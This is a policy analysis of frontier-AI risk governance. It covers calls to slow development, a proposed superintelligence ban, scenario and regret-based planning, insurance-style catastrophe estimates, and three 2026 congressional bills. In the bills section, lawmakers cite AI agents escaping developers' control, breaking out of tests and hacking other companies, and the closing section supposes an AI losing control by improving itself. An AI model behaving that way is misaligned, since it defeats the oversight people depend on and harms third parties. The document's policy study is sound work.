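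Sarma and colleagues, who reviewed forecasts of artificial general intelligence for RAND in 2026, suggest that governments rethink plans that assume slow progress if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. The second development may be the better warning, because it could show that progress is about to speed up. But AI companies hold the data and have commercial reasons not to share it. Sarma and colleagues propose that companies measure automation in a standard way and agree, perhaps with the government's help, to exchange results.

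A trigger can also come too late. A company might spend months using a new model to build its successor before releasing either. A rule that applies only at release would do nothing about dangers that arise in those months.

### Slowing down or stopping

In the June essay, Amodei warned that AI might later resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft and need much tougher rules, but advised people not to get ahead of themselves. On September 12, 2026, four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei published *We must pace the frontier*. Its central demand was to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (CP24, *Anthropic CEO calls for ‘pacing the frontier’ of AI race*, 2026). Amodei wrote that progress would still seem fast and that people would have to use the extra time wisely. Puel's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*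 (2026) reprinted the essay in French and asked whether Amodei was abandoning an earlier doctrine. Amodei told CBS News that the exponential growth of AI was a "warning sign".

Others in the industry agreed at least in part. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 AI workers petitioned the American government for regulation and that Altman supported a voluntary slowdown.

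A slowdown can be justified without a very high p(doom). If a year without AI medicine leads to about as many expected deaths as a 0.007% chance of extinction, as in the earlier example, someone who puts the risk at 1% should accept a year's delay if it removes more than about 1/140 of that risk. Other lost benefits would raise this threshold, but probably not by enough to make it hard to meet. The more difficult condition is that the slowdown must actually reduce the risk.

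Critics doubt that a slowdown would work. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the same systems may arrive a little later from a different country. Companies could also keep buying chips during the slowdown and improve their models very quickly once it ended. Both objections are weaker if an agreement covers every leading company and also limits computing power, but that agreement would be much harder to reach. Critics also question Amodei's motives. When he called for mandatory tests in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its own dominance or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. A company's motives don't determine whether a slowdown would work, but they are a good reason not to let the companies write the rules.

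Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The objection is serious because nobody has built a superintelligence, so a ban has to describe the systems that might lead to one, and existing products may fit that description. A narrower description would spare those products but might let a company build systems that fall just outside it. According to Reason, Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

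Supporting a permanent ban also requires a stronger belief than supporting a pause. If researchers could make superintelligence safe in twenty years, a permanent ban would deny its benefits to everyone born later. Supporters therefore have to believe that nobody will ever make it safe, or that people are better off without superintelligence even if it is safe.

### Planning without an agreed probability

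Military planners disagree about how likely a war over Taiwan is but plan for one anyway, and Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments treat AI the same way. Planners should choose scenarios that are plausible, consequential and hard to handle, including some in which very capable AI arrives within a few years, rather than argue over precise probabilities. Planning for a hard scenario often produces tools that also work in an easier one. Sarma and colleagues would start safety measures when new AI abilities appear and labour policies when jobs start to disappear, but they think investment in innovation should continue whatever the forecasts.

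They also think governments use forecasts too little because forecasters rarely explain what difference a decision would make. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a particular law would lower it. Forecasters should therefore estimate how the future would change under different policies. To improve the forecasts themselves, they recommend that governments and charities pay for a wider range of methods, independent checks of influential models, and tests of AI ability by people outside the AI companies. If powerful AI could arrive in the late 2020s, an annual review would be too slow, so officials should follow several indicators continuously.

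Whoever picks the scenarios strongly influences the result. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 scenarios in an American emergency-planning exercise involved terrorism, which skewed the list of needed capabilities towards terrorism. To avoid this, they classify AI threats by three yes-or-no questions, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and look for a scenario that fits each of the eight combinations of answers. This makes bias easier to see, though planners still have to choose the questions.

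Researchers at RAND developed *robust decision making* in the early 2000s. Analysts using this method test each policy against many possible futures to find when it fails. They then change the policy to reduce those failures and test it again. Planners have used methods like this for Dutch flood defences and American military spending.

One way to compare policies is by *regret*, the difference between a policy's result in a given future and the result of the best policy for that future. The following example uses invented numbers. Resilience alone costs $1,000 per person and removes 10% of the risk of extinction. Conditional rules cost $2,000 and remove 20%, but if the risk is high, they tighten, cost $50,000 and remove 57%. An immediate pause costs $50,000 and removes 60%. Each life is worth $10 million, as before.

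| Policy | Regret if the risk is 0.01% | If it is 1% | If it is 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience only | $0 | $9,000 | $451,000 | $451,000 |
| Conditional rules | $900 | $0 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Immediate pause | $48,500 | $8,000 | $0 | $48,500 |

If the risk is 10%, for instance, the pause reduces it to 4%, an expected loss of $400,000 per person. The pause also costs $50,000, for a total of $450,000. Resilience reduces the risk only to 9%, an expected loss of $900,000, and costs $1,000, for a total of $901,000. The regret from choosing resilience is the difference, $451,000.

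A government that wants to minimize its largest regret chooses conditional rules, and it doesn't have to say how likely each column is. But this result depends on the warning arriving in time, and equally on which risk levels the columns include. If the rules tighten later and remove only 50% of a 10% risk, their regret rises to $100,000 and the pause becomes the better choice. If the highest risk on the list is 30% instead of 10%, conditional rules have a regret of $90,000 there, and the pause is again the better choice. Somebody still has to decide which risks are plausible enough to include, so a milder form of the dispute about probability remains.

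The decision rule can also affect which capabilities rank highest. Mobilising institutions did well under most of the rules that Mengesha and colleagues tried. But when they counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis outright, mobilising institutions qualified in just 4% of scenarios, while the ability to contain a deployed model came first with 32%. These ratings are preliminary, but they give reason not to assume that broadly useful measures are also the decisive ones.

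Carpenter and colleagues want to combine scenarios with insurance, following the example of an exercise the American government runs for insurers that cover terrorism. In 2024 the government asked them to imagine that a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and a large amount of radioactive caesium had exploded in central Atlanta on a Tuesday at 11 a.m. It specified the wind and how far the caesium would spread. The insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers, although no such attack had ever happened.

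For AI, one team would describe possible catastrophes in similar detail, and a separate team of underwriters would estimate how likely each is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the teams would then repeat the process. Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Each round is supposed to move some catastrophes from the third group to the second. This addresses what they call the Lucretius problem, the habit of inferring future dangers only from past ones.

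They start from a standard model in insurance, in which the total loss up to time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. If catastrophes arrive at an average rate of λ a year, the expected yearly loss is λ times the average loss. Suppose past AI accidents have cost $1 billion once every five years, or $200 million a year on average. The writers then describe a disaster that would cost $2 trillion, and the underwriters give it a 1 in 1,000 chance each year. It adds $2 billion to the expected yearly loss, so an analyst who used only past accidents would have underestimated the total by a factor of eleven.

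The procedure can also lower estimates. Underwriters may find that a frightening story depends on something implausible, and they can say so more easily if they are kept separate from the writers. This should help counter people's tendency to find detailed stories too believable, which is one of the better reasons to distrust doom scenarios.

The comparison with terrorism leaves out the hardest part, which is estimating how likely the catastrophe is. Under the instructions for the Atlanta scenario, insurers estimate only what they would lose if the bomb went off. AI forecasters disagree mainly about likelihood, and underwriters would have no more data about that than anyone else. They would also have no special reason to think carefully about extinction, because an insurer can't lose more than it owns, so any disaster large enough to bankrupt it would cost it as much as extinction. The method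 is therefore more promising for large cyberattacks than for human extinction.

### Three bills in Congress

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), there were three serious bills on frontier AI by December 4. None is law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Their sponsors don't state a p(doom), but the powers they ask for imply different views of the danger.

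| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | Main feature | Implied view of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised version from Representative Lori Trahan | Independent evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Outsiders should check companies' work, but it's too early for detailed standards |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Nobody should presume that a powerful new model is safe |
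| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies, safety standards and limits on how fast capabilities grow | The danger may appear before release and grow too fast for ordinary oversight |

The FRONTIER Act has changed most. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the first version in July. It covered developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan. The bill required transparency, outside audits and assessments of catastrophic risk. Obernolte said it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers "clear rules of the road", as reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

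It would also have overridden state safeguards. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, objected to this in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. Trahan published a summary of the revised bill on November 19, according to Targeted News Service. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. Like the other two bills, it now leaves stronger state laws in place.

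Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, Targeted News Service reports. Its licensing system would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. The administration has also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of the three and the only one with sponsors from both parties. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally, which addresses the weakness of rules that apply only at release. Developers would be liable if their models did unintended harm to third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, could require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep humans meaningfully in charge of the work. Hashim and colleagues point out that the center could use these powers to ban fully automated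 AI research. They consider timing the bill's biggest problem. The government's emergency powers to halt dangerous models would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start, as long as the whole period of unrestricted development in Gan's example.

The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse. Schiff will then probably have to reintroduce the MONITOR Act. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act have not yet introduced their bill.

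### How opponents use the charge of speculation

Opponents of AI bills have argued since at least 2024 that the risks are speculative. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, complained that SB 1047 concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrated harms such as misinformation and discrimination. In his veto message, Governor Newsom agreed that California shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe, but said that regulation should follow from an empirical analysis of what AI systems can do. His position leaves room for a law like SB 53, which requires companies to produce some of the evidence for such an analysis.

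A subtler version of the charge concerns what legislators can know. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that Amodei himself describes AI as complex, changing and impossible to understand completely, and argues that legislators should show the same humility. Definitions in current bills may not fit future models. The first FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, for example, could miss a model that is just as dangerous but was trained with fewer operations using better methods. This is a reason to let a regulator update the definitions, but it doesn't show that a law would work better without any definition of a dangerous model.

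Supporters have also changed their argument since 2024. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) says that people in California have been warning of an existential threat for years, but he relies mainly on recent cases in which developers lost control of AI agents, which he calls "science fiction come to life". In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs similarly complains that companies write their own rules while their models break out of tests and hack other companies. Maloy, the bill's Republican sponsor, says only that developers should be able to show "they've done their homework" before a powerful system goes into wide use.

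Calling AI risk speculative is a weak objection to rules that respond to incidents that have already happened, including most rules on testing, security and reporting. It is a stronger objection to limits on how fast AI may improve, because those limits rely on a forecast. No company has yet lost control of an AI because the system improved itself too quickly. Supporters of the limits can reply that after the first such accident there might be nobody left to pass a law, but that reply works only if the accident is likely enough to justify the limits.
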